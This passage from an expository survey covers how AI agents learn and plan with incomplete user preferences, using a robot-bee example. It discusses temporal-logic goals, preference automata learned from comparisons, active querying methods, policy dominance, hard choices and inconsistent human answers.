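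Two utility functions can also fit the same order but make different policies optimal. In an example from Drago, Mussi and Metelli's *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, a user ranks three trajectories. A cautious policy produces the best or the second-best with equal probability. A risky one produces the best with 80% probability and the worst otherwise. If the trajectories' utilities are 4, 2 and 0, the risky policy has the higher expected utility, 3.2 against 3. If they are 4, 2 and −2, the cautious policy does, with 3 against 2.8.

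If the order is total, one policy is at least as good as another under every utility that fits the order if and only if it is at least as likely to produce one of the n best trajectories, for every n. The cautious policy is less likely to produce the best trajectory (50% against 80%) but more likely to produce one of the best two (100% against 80%), so the order alone doesn't determine which policy is better.

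Rewards can work again if the state includes more of the past. If the robot's state records which flowers it has pollinated and in what order, a reward can depend on whether it pollinated daisies after tulips. But the agent then has to know which parts of the past matter to the user, which it usually has to learn from her too.

### Goals as temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, can express many goals about time. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, and each variable is true or false at each step. The logic adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

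- X A: A is true at the next step
- F A: A is true now or at some later step
- G A: A is true now and at every later step
- A U B: B is true now or later, and A is true at every step until then

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) includes the patterns F(a and F b) and G(if a then F b) among its test cases. F(tulips and F daisies) means that the robot pollinates tulips at some point and daisies later. G(if tulips then F daisies) means that every time the robot pollinates tulips, it pollinates daisies later.

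| Trace | F(tulips and F daisies) | G(if tulips then F daisies) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips, daisies | True | True |
| Daisies, tulips | False | False |
| Tulips, daisies, tulips | True | False |
| Daisies, daisies | False | True |

Neither formula quite means "tulips first", since both are true if the robot does daisies, tulips and then daisies again. The supervisor's best goal is *((not daisies and not orchids) U tulips) and F(daisies or orchids)*.

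An LTLf formula describes a set of traces, just as a propositional formula describes a set of outcomes. For every LTLf formula, there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces in its set, but some automata accept sets that no LTLf formula describes. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the traces in which an event happens an even number of times, and no LTLf formula describes that set.

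### A machine that ranks sequences

An ordinary finite automaton reads a sequence one event at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. Rahmani and Fu use a preference automaton, or PDFA (preference deterministic finite automaton), which gives the sequence a rank instead. It has four parts:

- a finite set of states, including a start state
- a rule that gives the next state for every state and event
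- a finite set of ranks with a partial order, which is a preorder in which no two different ranks are equally good
- a function that assigns a rank to every state

To compare two sequences, the agent runs each through the automaton. If both end in the same rank, the user is indifferent. If one ends in a higher rank, she prefers it. Otherwise, the sequences are incomparable.

Rahmani and Fu's main example has two events, *a* and *b*, and uses colours as ranks. Its four states record whether each event has happened an even or an odd number of times.

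| Number of *a*s | Number of *b*s | Rank | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Blue | *aa*, *bb* |
| Odd | Even | Orange | *a*, *abb* |
| Even | Odd | Orange | *b*, *bbb* |
| Odd | Odd | Green | *ab*, *ba* |

Blue and green are both better than orange but can't be ranked against each other. For example, a user with two light switches might dislike having only one light on but be unable to choose between both on and both off. She prefers *bb* to *a*, is indifferent between *a* and *bbb*, and can't rank *bb* against *ba*.

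An automaton with six states is enough for the robot bee: one for nothing so far, one for each type of flower alone, and one for each of the two goals that involve a second type. An agent can plan with such an automaton by tracking both the automaton's state and the state of the world.

### Learning the automaton from comparisons

The learner starts with a sample of comparisons between finite sequences of events, called words in automata theory. For each pair, the user has said that she prefers one word, is indifferent between the two, or finds them incomparable.

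The algorithm first links every pair of words that the user is indifferent between. Words connected directly or through other words form a group, and each group becomes a rank. In Rahmani and Fu's sample, *a*, *aba*, *abb*, *baa* and *bbb* form the orange group, and *aa*, *bb* and *aabb* form the blue one.

Next, the algorithm orders the groups. If the user prefers a word in one group to a word in another, the first group ranks higher. For example, she prefers *bb* to *abb*, so the blue group ranks above the orange group. The algorithm then adds the rankings that follow by transitivity.

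The third step builds a prefix tree, which has a state for every beginning of every word in the sample. This tree has 15 states, including one for the empty word ε. Only the states for words in the sample have a rank so far.

The tree covers only the words in the sample, so the algorithm generalises by merging states. It takes the states in order of the words that reach them, shorter words first and words of equal length alphabetically, and tries to merge each state with the earlier ones. After a merge, the same event may lead from one state to two different ones. The algorithm then has to merge those two as well, and so on down the branches. If this would combine two states with different ranks, the algorithm cancels the whole merge. A state without a rank can merge with any other.

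| State | Result | Reason, or further merges |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Stays separate | If merged with ε, *a* would lead to both an orange state and *aa*, which is blue |
| *b* | Stays separate | If merged with ε, *a* would lead to both *a* (orange) and *ba* (green); if merged with *a*, to *aa* (blue) and *ba* (green) |
| *aa* | Merges with ε | *aab* joins *b*, and *aabb* joins *bb* |
| *ab* | Stays separate | If merged with ε, for example, *aa* would lead to both ε (now blue) and *abaa* (green) |
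| *ba* | Merges with *ab* | *baa* joins *aba* |
| *bb* | Merges with ε | *bbb* joins *b* |
| *aba* | Merges with *b* | *abaa* joins *ab* |
| *abb* | Merges with *a* | *abbb* joins *ab* |

Only ε, *a*, *b* and *ab* are left, and they are the four states of the original automaton. The automaton now ranks words of any length made of *a*s and *b*s, although the user compared only a few short ones.

### When the result is right

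Many automata fit any given sample, and the natural choice is the smallest. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether a PDFA with at most k states fits a sample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed automaton is easy, since the agent only has to run the words through it and compare their ranks with the user's answers.

Finding the smallest PDFA that fits a sample of preferences is hard because it includes the older NP-hard problem of finding an automaton with at most k states that accepts every word on one list and rejects every word on another. To express that problem as one about preferences, suppose a user prefers every word on the first list to every word on the second and is indifferent among the words within each list. An automaton with k states can separate the lists exactly when a PDFA with k states fits the user's preferences. Unless P = NP, therefore, no efficient algorithm can find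 the smallest PDFA for every sample.

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm is efficient because it never reconsiders a merge it has accepted, but this means that a poor sample can lead it to the wrong automaton. They prove that it finds the smallest automaton equivalent to the user's if the sample is characteristic, which requires four things:

- The prefix tree covers every transition of the user's automaton.
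- Take the shortest word that leads to some state, and any shortest word extended by one event. If the two lead to different states, the sample has to show it: after adding the same ending to both, the user prefers one or finds them incomparable.
- Every state of the user's automaton is the end of some word in the sample.
- For every two words in the sample, if the user is indifferent or prefers one, this follows from the comparisons.

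In the four-state example, the shortest words are ε, *a*, *b* and *ab*, and the first condition requires the tree to contain nine particular prefixes. An agent can't check most of these conditions, because they refer to the automaton it is trying to learn.

### Testing it on the robot bee

Rahmani and Fu generated random words about flowers, averaging three visits in length, and used the true automaton to compare them. In one experiment they compared each word with a third of the others in its sample, and in another with half. For each sample size, they drew ten samples and counted how often the algorithm found the right automaton.

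| Words in the sample | Right automaton, compared with a third | Right automaton, compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 300 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 600 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 700 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The algorithm can succeed even when a sample isn't characteristic. None of the samples with 100 words were characteristic, but the algorithm still learned the right automaton from three of them in each experiment. The test counts any error as a failure, so it doesn't show how many sequences the wrong automata ranked incorrectly.

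More words didn't always help. With a third of the comparisons, successes fell from six to three when the sample grew from 200 to 300 words. With only ten samples, this could be chance, but the fourth condition may also explain it. From 300 words on, every sample that wasn't characteristic violated that condition. Few words consist only of tulips, so if a sample gains a long one, the random comparisons may not pair it with any of the others. The algorithm then gives that word a rank of its own.

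The computation took at most about 40 seconds, but the number of comparisons would be a serious problem with a real supervisor. Comparing each of 200 words with half of the others takes at least about 10,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, she would need almost 28 hours to teach the robot an order with four ranks. She would also have to distinguish indifference from incomparability every time, because the algorithm forms its groups from answers of indifference.

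### When nobody asked

The algorithm builds its order only from strict preferences. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups, it treats them as incomparable, whether the user said she couldn't choose or nobody asked her.

Suppose the supervisor says she prefers tulips then daisies to daisies alone, and tulips alone to daisies alone. If nobody asks her to compare the two better sequences, the learned order leaves them incomparable. The robot might then stop after the tulips with plenty of battery left, because its order doesn't rank stopping there below continuing to the daisies. Missing answers of indifference instead split one rank into several, which blocks merges that should have happened and leaves the automaton with too many states.

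The sample does contain the information needed to avoid the first error, because it records "incomparable" as an answer. An agent could list the pairs that the user has neither compared nor called incomparable, and ask about them before relying on the order. But Rahmani and Fu's learner is passive, so it can't ask questions, and it has to start over if it receives a new comparison.

### Asking for labels and comparisons

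Most active methods for learning automata build on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a single sequence is acceptable, not whether the user prefers one outcome to another. We call the answer a label to avoid confusing it with a preference.

In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) have the user label some sequences as acceptable or unacceptable and compare others, which people tend to find easier than labelling. Their agent learns a specification, meaning the set of all acceptable sequences. They assume that the user never prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one. If she prefers "tulips then daisies" to "tulips alone", the agent can rule out every specification that accepts "tulips alone" but not "tulips then daisies". If she finds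 two sequences incomparable, the agent learns nothing about which are acceptable.

At each step, the agent considers a few candidate specifications and picks the label question and the comparison that would each rule out the most of them. It then chooses between the two based on how much effort each takes to answer and how useful each type of question has been so far. If many pairs are incomparable, it asks for more labels.

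Shah and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to learn to visit a dryer after getting wet and before recharging. They simulated the user and made about a tenth of the comparisons incomparable. As they raised the effort assigned to a label, the agent asked for fewer labels but needed about two extra comparisons for each one it saved, which is worthwhile only if a comparison takes less than half the effort of a label. L* needed 11 labels for the same task. Shah and colleagues' agent needed fewer once a label was assigned four times the effort of a comparison, though it asked more questions overall.

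### Finding a trace on which two formulas disagree

Roy and Huang's agent asks the user only for labels and, optionally, hints in ordinary language. Unlike L*, it makes no equivalence queries. It lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far and takes the smallest as its hypothesis. It then picks another formula from the list, searches for a trace on which one of the two is true and the other false, and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable.

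For example, if the agent is unsure whether the supervisor wants F(tulips and F daisies) or G(if tulips then F daisies), it can ask about the sequence tulips, daisies, tulips. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other formula on the list that doesn't fit the answer. If no trace distinguishes a rival formula from the hypothesis, the two are equivalent, and the agent drops the rival without asking.

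Roy and Huang tested the method with a simulated user on 36 target formulas, running each five times. When the agent continued until no distinguishable rival formula was left, it found a formula equivalent to the target every time. After starting with ten labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 further labels for the 20 targets where any trace was possible, and 2.5 for the 16 targets set in simulated environments. One reason for the difference is that different formulas can agree on every trace that is possible in an environment. In a taxi simulation, "the passenger arrives" and "the taxi picks up the passenger, who then arrives" are equivalent because the passenger can't arrive without being picked up.

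For the largest targets, there were about four million candidate formulas on average, and the agent needed about 21 labels, including the first ten. Halving four million candidates until one is left takes 22 steps, so the questions were nearly as informative as yes/no questions can be. The agent can succeed with slightly fewer than 22 labels because many candidates are equivalent.

The agent could fail if it stopped early, after comparing its hypothesis with only three rivals. With unrestricted traces, it succeeded in between 64 and 100 of the 100 runs, depending on which rivals it tried first. In the environments, it succeeded in at most 64 of 80 runs. The three rivals were often the same hypothesis written differently.

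The agent also had the advantage of knowing the size of the target formula to within one, which it wouldn't know with a real user. A search one size larger than in the main tests took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Roy and Huang leave a study with people to future work.

A single formula divides sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it can express only two ranks. An agent that learned only the formula for "tulips first, then another type of flower" would know what the supervisor wants most, but not what to do if it starts to rain after the first tulip.

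### Learning a whole order by asking

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* to learn an order with any finite number of ranks. L* keeps a table with beginnings of sequences as rows and endings as columns. Each cell contains the label of the sequence formed by joining the two. If two beginnings have identical rows, the algorithm treats them as the same state.

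A comparison reveals only how two sequences rank relative to each other, so Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm, REMAP, puts an unknown in each cell of its table. It sorts the sequences by asking the user to compare them, and gives tied sequences the same unknown. Once the table describes a complete automaton, a constraint solver replaces the unknowns with values in the right order. REMAP then makes an equivalence query, and any counterexample has to come with its correct value.

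For an automaton with n states and v possible values, REMAP needs at most n + v − 1 equivalence queries, or six for four states and three values. The number of comparisons grows roughly with n² and the length of the longest counterexample. In tests on 14 simulated tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail or making tools in the right order, sorting N sequences took about 0.21 × N × ln N comparisons. If that trend holds, sorting 200 sequences would take about 220 comparisons, compared with about 10,000 in the robot bee test.

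As with CP-nets, a user could hardly answer equivalence queries directly. Hsiung and colleagues show that tests on random sequences can replace these queries if the agent only has to be probably and approximately right. To be 95% confident that the automaton gets at most 5% of such sequences wrong, the agent needs at least 74 sequences for the first test and 144 for the sixth. The user would have to notice and correct any wrong value among them, which requires more than comparing two sequences. In the experiments, the teacher was a program that always answered consistently.

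REMAP also needs a total preorder, so it can't learn the robot bee's goals or even the four-state example with blue and green incomparable. Rahmani and Fu allow incomparable ranks in their automata but leave active learning to future work.

Even a simple questioning rule would help. The agent could keep one word from each rank it has found and ask the user to compare every new word with those. If the user is indifferent between the new word and one of them, the new word belongs to that rank. Otherwise, it starts a new rank. With four ranks, 200 words would take at most 800 questions, and no two ranks would look incomparable just because the agent hadn't asked about them. At ten seconds per question, 800 questions would still take over two hours, so the agent would also have to choose its words as carefully as Roy and Huang's agent chooses its traces.

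## What should an agent do with outcomes the user cannot rank?

The robot bee's supervisor can't rank pollinating only tulips against pollinating two types of flower, starting with daisies or orchids. If the battery lasts for only one of these, the robot must still act, and what it should do depends on why it has no preference on record.

| Why there is no preference | What that means | What the agent can do |
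|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Both outcomes are equally good to her | Take either, for example the cheaper one |
| Incomparability | She has considered both, and neither is at least as good as the other | Rule out anything worse than what it could have had, then choose by one of the methods below |
| She hasn't thought about it | She has no view yet but could form one | Give her facts, time or experience, and ask again |
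| Nobody asked her | She may have a clear preference | Ask |

A user might say "neither" in the first three cases. In the fourth, planners often assume the outcomes are incomparable, as Rahmani and Fu's learner does. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) makes the same assumption for a cleaning robot whose user is known to prefer visiting either region B or region E to visiting region A. How the user compares B with E is unknown, and asking one question might settle it.

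Indifference and incomparability are hard to tell apart. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty in 1954 and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". For any two outcomes, that relation holds in at least one direction, and it holds in both whether the user is indifferent or can't compare them.

### The small-improvement test

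Philosophers separate the two by improving one option slightly, as in the earlier example of the upgraded night flight. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, and he might well have been just as torn if he could have contributed a little more to the fight.

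An agent can run the same test with money. Suppose a traveller can't choose between a night flight and a day flight. The agent first checks that she prefers the night flight with €20 off to the same flight at full price, because an improvement she can't notice, like a single grain of sugar, wouldn't show whether she was indifferent. It then asks whether she prefers the discounted night flight to the day flight. If she doesn't, she wasn't indifferent between the original two.

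The test can rule out indifference but can't establish it. If she takes the discounted flight, she may have been indifferent before, or the €20 may have settled a choice she previously couldn't make. The test also doesn't distinguish outcomes she can't compare from outcomes she hasn't thought about. A traveller who has no idea how she would feel after a night flight may also be unmoved by €20. Wang argues that the student's choice would stay hard even if he could predict all the consequences, though a minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because people lack knowledge. An agent can at least supply the missing facts and ask again.

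### Should an agent accept an incomplete order?

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* notes that this axiom is commonly defended on the grounds that people do make choices in the end. But a choice doesn't always show a preference. In Wang's example, someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deliberating. If an agent records a preference for Lisbon when the choice was arbitrary, it might later turn down a cheap trip to Barcelona that the user would have happily taken.

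*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned the completeness axiom, and that Robert Aumann argued in 1962 against forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that machines that assist people can be safe only if they allow for incomplete preferences.

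The best-known argument against incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of acceptable trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the traveller has a direct night flight in comfort class. She can't rank it against an indirect day flight, so her agent accepts a swap. She can't rank the day flight against the same night flight in economy either, so the agent accepts another swap. She is now back on the night flight but in economy, which she likes less than comfort class, and she may have paid a fee for each change.

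This can't happen with a complete order. If she prefers the comfort seat to the economy seat on the night flight, she must also prefer either the comfort seat to the day flight or the day flight to the economy seat. Otherwise the economy seat would be at least as good as the day flight, and the day flight at least as good as the comfort seat, which contradicts her preference for the comfort seat. So the agent would refuse at least one of the swaps.

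One reply is that the traveller's incomplete order permits these swaps but doesn't require them. Someone with cyclic preferences strictly prefers each trade in the cycle, so refusing one means acting against a preference. The traveller's agent can refuse either swap without acting against any of her preferences. If it knows that both offers are coming, it can compare the possible results and see that the economy seat is worse than the comfort seat.

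If the agent doesn't know the offers in advance, it can refuse anything worse than something it has already given up. After trading the comfort seat for the day flight, it would refuse the economy seat. Defenders of completeness can object that two agents holding the same day flight, for users with the same preferences, would then respond differently to the same offer because of bookings that no longer exist. This seems a minor drawback for an agent acting on someone's behalf. The agent only has to keep a record of past bookings, while a made-up preference could lose the user a trip she would have liked.

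Uncertainty creates a problem that memory doesn't solve. Suppose a traveller can't weigh sleep against working time. A day flight scores 1 for sleep and 0 for working time, a night flight scores 0 and 1, and an evening flight scores 0.45 on both. She can't rank the evening flight against either of the others. But an even chance of the day or the night flight has an expected score of 0.5 on both. An agent that compares expected scores would therefore choose this gamble over the evening flight, although she doesn't prefer either the day or the night flight to the evening one.

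The principle of Negative Dominance forbids this, because it allows a preference for one gamble over another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a sufficiently rich set of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and the standard Independence axiom. Under Independence, anyone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. This result is a more serious objection than the money pump, because both principles are plausible and a designer may have to give one up.

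### Comparing policies by "this outcome or better"

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, compare policies using only the user's order, without scores. For each outcome, they calculate the probability that a policy produces that outcome or a better one. One policy dominates another if this probability is at least as high for every outcome and higher for at least one:

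Pr(x or better under π) ≥ Pr(x or better under π′) for every outcome x, with > for some x

In the robot bee's garden, the best goal is p1 (tulips first, then another type), the two middle goals are p2 (two types, starting with daisies or orchids) and p3 (only tulips), and the worst is p4. Every policy is certain to produce p4 or better, so only three probabilities matter. The table compares three invented policies.

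| Policy | Probabilities of p1, p2, p3, p4 | p1 | p1 or p2 | p1 or p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

X dominates Z because it is ahead in all three columns. X and Y are incomparable, since X is more likely to produce p2 and Y is more likely to produce p3. Y doesn't dominate Z either, because Z has the higher probability of p1 or p2. The small-improvement test gives the same result, since X improves on Z but neither can be ranked against Y.

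This comparison satisfies Negative Dominance. In the flight example, it leaves the gamble and the evening flight unranked, because it doesn't use the scores that made the gamble look better.

To find undominated policies, Rahmani and colleagues combine the MDP with the preference automaton and give the robot several objectives. In the garden, these are to maximize the probabilities of p1, of p1 or p2, and of p1 or p3. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They prove that every Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated in the user's order, so the robot can use existing multi-objective planning methods.

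A simple method is to give each objective a positive weight and solve an ordinary MDP. With every weight set to 1, ending in p1 earns 3 points because it counts towards all three objectives, ending in p2 or p3 earns 1 point, and ending in p4 earns nothing. Different weights lead to different undominated policies.

Rahmani and colleagues tested this in a simulated garden with rain and a bird, where the agent had enough battery for 12 steps. They drew 100 random sets of weights and found that none of the resulting policies dominated another. Here are four of those policies.

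| p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 19% | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| 15% | 58% | 25% | 2% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The robot reached p1 less than a quarter of the time, even when p1 had most of the weight, because it rarely had time to pollinate a second type of flower. Trying for p1 often produced p3 instead, because the robot ran out of time after pollinating the tulips. The supervisor's order doesn't show whether trying for p1 is better than getting p2 for certain.

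### What the dominance rule assumes

*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) considers three ways to compare policies, called weak, weak* and strong. The weak version uses the condition above, "this outcome or better". The weak* version uses the probability of avoiding each outcome and everything worse. The strong version compares policies on every set of outcomes that includes everything better than its members. The three are equivalent if the order is total, but can differ if it isn't.

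Suppose one policy gives an even chance of p1 or p4, and another gives an even chance of p2 or p3.

| Probability of | p1 or p4 | p2 or p3 | Versions that check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 50% | 0% | Weak, strong |
| p1 or p2 | 50% | 50% | All |
| p1 or p3 | 50% | 50% | All |
| Anything but p4 | 50% | 100% | Weak*, strong |

The gamble on p1 dominates under the weak version, the safer policy dominates under weak*, and the strong version leaves them unranked. Rahmani and colleagues give an example with the same reversal.

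Utilities explain the disagreement. The gamble has the higher expected utility exactly when p1 and p4 together are worth more than p2 and p3 together. The supervisor's order doesn't determine whether they are, so the weak and weak* versions each assume something she never specified. In the garden, the strong version ranks one policy above another only if every utility function that fits her order does too. It is more cautious and can leave more policies to choose from, but it seems the right default for an agent that knows only the order. For X, Y and Z, it gives the same result as the weak version.

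### Planning against an opponent

*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) extends this kind of planning to games between two players with opposite preferences. Finding Pareto-optimal strategies in such games is computationally hard, so the paper gives each outcome a number called a rank. Outcomes that no other outcome beats have rank 0, outcomes beaten only by rank 0 outcomes have rank 1, and so on. For the robot bee, p1 has rank 0, p2 and p3 have rank 1, and p4 has rank 2. The agent looks for the lowest rank that it can guarantee with probability one, whatever its opponent does.

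In one example, a drone tries to deliver three packages on a five-by-five grid while a second drone tries to stop it. The first drone prefers delivering package 1, or packages 2 and 3 together, to delivering only package 2 or only package 3. The calculation shows which starting cells are safe. From some starting cells, the second drone can prevent every delivery. If the second drone can't keep the first from picking up packages, the first can guarantee a result of rank 0.

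Ranks are easier to compute than a full comparison, but they lose information. If a user prefers A to B and C to D and can't rank any other pair, C has a lower rank than B even though she can't compare the two. The method also considers only what is certain. In the garden example, it would accept the policy that always produces p2 and reject one with even a 1% risk of p4. Kulkarni and colleagues warn against treating incomparable outcomes as equally good, and the same caution applies to outcomes of equal rank.

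### Who should choose among the undominated policies?

Dominance narrows the options, but someone or something still has to choose among those left. If the agent relies on weights, whoever set them has already chosen, perhaps without realizing it. Even equal weights favored some outcomes in the garden, where they led to p3 70% of the time and p2 5%. When Rahmani and colleagues made the robot's movements unreliable and kept the weights the same, it reached p2 82% of the time and p3 only 12%. Wang describes a similar problem in self-driving cars, where engineers use test scenarios to tune the weights of safety, comfort and progress, and nobody claims that the result is the right way to distribute risk.

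An alternative is to let the user choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. Wang objects that a car would be useless and possibly dangerous if it handed over every such choice. People can instead choose a policy in advance. In a study of liver transplants that Wang discusses, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, identified the ones that no other rule dominated, and left the choice among them to policymakers. The chosen rule can then rank patients automatically whenever a liver becomes available. The bee's supervisor could likewise pick one of the four policies before takeoff. She may find this easier than ranking p2 against p3, because the policies also differ in their chances of p1 and p4.

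The agent could also choose at random. Tossing a coin seems fine to Wang when the choice is between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not when it is between joining the Free French and caring for one's mother. An agent that tosses a coin has to remember the result, or later trades could leave its user with something worse than she had.

People sometimes resolve a hard choice by changing what they care about. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their goals in a similar way, and that it may be unwise to build one. An agent that can change its goals could drift away from what its user wants, and perhaps people should keep making some trade-offs themselves.

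### Can an agent that optimises recognise a hard choice?

An agent has to recognise that a choice is hard before it can hand it over. Wang argues that agents designed as optimisers can't do this. An agent that adds up weighted objectives gives each option a single number, so one option always wins or the two are tied. An agent that looks for Pareto-optimal options can't tell which of them the user finds hard to compare. Three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges are both Pareto-optimal, whether the user is indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Two options can both be Pareto-optimal even when the user clearly prefers one, as with preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, if cake counts as an objective.

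This argument works when the objectives are quantities like apples and oranges, but not when they represent the user's own order. Every preorder has a multi-utility representation, like the traveller's scores for sleep and working time. A Pareto optimiser that uses those functions as its objectives can distinguish indifference, where two outcomes tie on every function, from incomparability, where each scores higher than the other on at least one. The robot bee's planner does something close to this. The obstacle is getting the right information from the user, not optimisation.

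Wang's own proposal supports the same conclusion. The agent would contain several reasonable sets of weights and treat a choice as hard when they give different rankings. Suppose one set gives sleep a weight of 0.45 and another gives it 0.55, with the rest on working time. A day flight scores 1 for sleep and 0 for work, and a night flight scores 0 and 1. The night flight ranks higher under the first set and the day flight under the second. Raising the day flight's sleep score to 1.1 doesn't change either ranking, so the choice passes the small-improvement test for incomparability. At 1.3, the day flight ranks higher under both sets and the choice is no longer hard. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it.

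An agent that is merely unsure of the user's weights would also keep a range of them, but another question could narrow that range. Wang is concerned with cases where no single set of weights is right, so more questions won't help. The calculations look the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the range alone whether to keep asking.

The agent could ask the user directly, but Wang doubts that this would work at scale. A survey could offer "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equal", but respondents would have to distinguish it reliably from indifference and uncertainty. Most people have never needed to make that distinction, and a small group of experts who understood it wouldn't represent everyone else.

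Drago and colleagues show what an agent could learn if users did give such answers. Common methods for training agents from human comparisons throw these cases away. Their model instead allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score:

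- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The constants α and β reflect how readily the user gives the last two answers, and γ reflects how sensitive she is to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, she calls an option better 94% of the time if it leads by 4 on both objectives. If it leads by 4 on one and trails by 4 on the other, she answers "incomparable" 78% of the time.

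The model has limits even if everyone answers perfectly. The agent has to know how many objectives there are, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can explain the same answers. Fitting the model can also get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. The bound on the error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. Most importantly, Drago and colleagues assume that "incomparable" answers reflect a real conflict between objectives, not confusion or missing information. Wang doubts that assumption, so their results don't resolve Wang's doubt.

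A personal agent has an advantage over a survey because it has one user and can ask follow-up questions. In the small-improvement test, the user only has to say whether she prefers one flight to another, with and without €20 off, so she doesn't need to understand the word "incommensurable". She may still be uncertain rather than torn, and the test adds at least two questions for each pair. But the agent needs to test only the pairs that affect its decision, and the robot bee has just one such pair, p2 and p3.

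## What if the user's answers are mistaken or inconsistent?

In the earlier flight example, a traveller who gave sleep a weight of w = 0.9 said by mistake that she preferred night flight B to day flight A. Suppose the agent then asks her to compare A with evening flight C, and she correctly says she prefers A. Her first answer implies that w is at most 0.5 and her second that it is at least 0.6, so no utility function fits both. An agent that uses minimax regret then has no utility functions left over which to compute regret. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) point out in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* that any method that treats answers as strict constraints can fail this way.

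### Where inconsistent answers come from

Random slips, such as the traveller clicking on the wrong flight, tend to matter less as the agent asks more questions, but systematic bias remains. If the website always lists the night flight first and she tends to pick whatever comes first, more questions of the same kind only make the agent more confident in the wrong preference order.

Sometimes the answers form a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced such cycles in 1969 with five gambles. From the first to the last, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 and the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Some students took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked almost the same, but took the better chance when choosing between the first and the last. No preorder fits such answers, but a cycle doesn't show what caused it. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson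 and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the choices of Tversky's eight students and found that random slips could explain the cycles of all but one student.

It is also possible that the user had no preference until the agent asked, and constructed one while answering.

### When the answer depends on the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, both were worth about $3.95. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

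In a 1979 experiment, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott found that students were less consistent when betting real money, though they had suspected people would be more careful with it. Students who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 70% of the time when the bets were real, compared with 56% when they were hypothetical.

An agent that asked these students for comparisons would learn the opposite order from one that asked for values. Random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, but most of the students' reversals went the same way. A common explanation is that people focus on the prize when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

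Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 how arbitrary a price can be. They asked students whether they would buy various goods for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But over 95% valued the keyboard more than a trackball. This is a reason to ask for comparisons instead of numbers, although Tversky's gambles show that comparisons can be unreliable too.

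If a user forms her preference while answering, there may be no earlier preference for the agent to recover. The agent can at least ask about an important trade-off in two different ways. If the answers disagree, it can give her more time or information before it relies on either answer.

### Checking one answer against others

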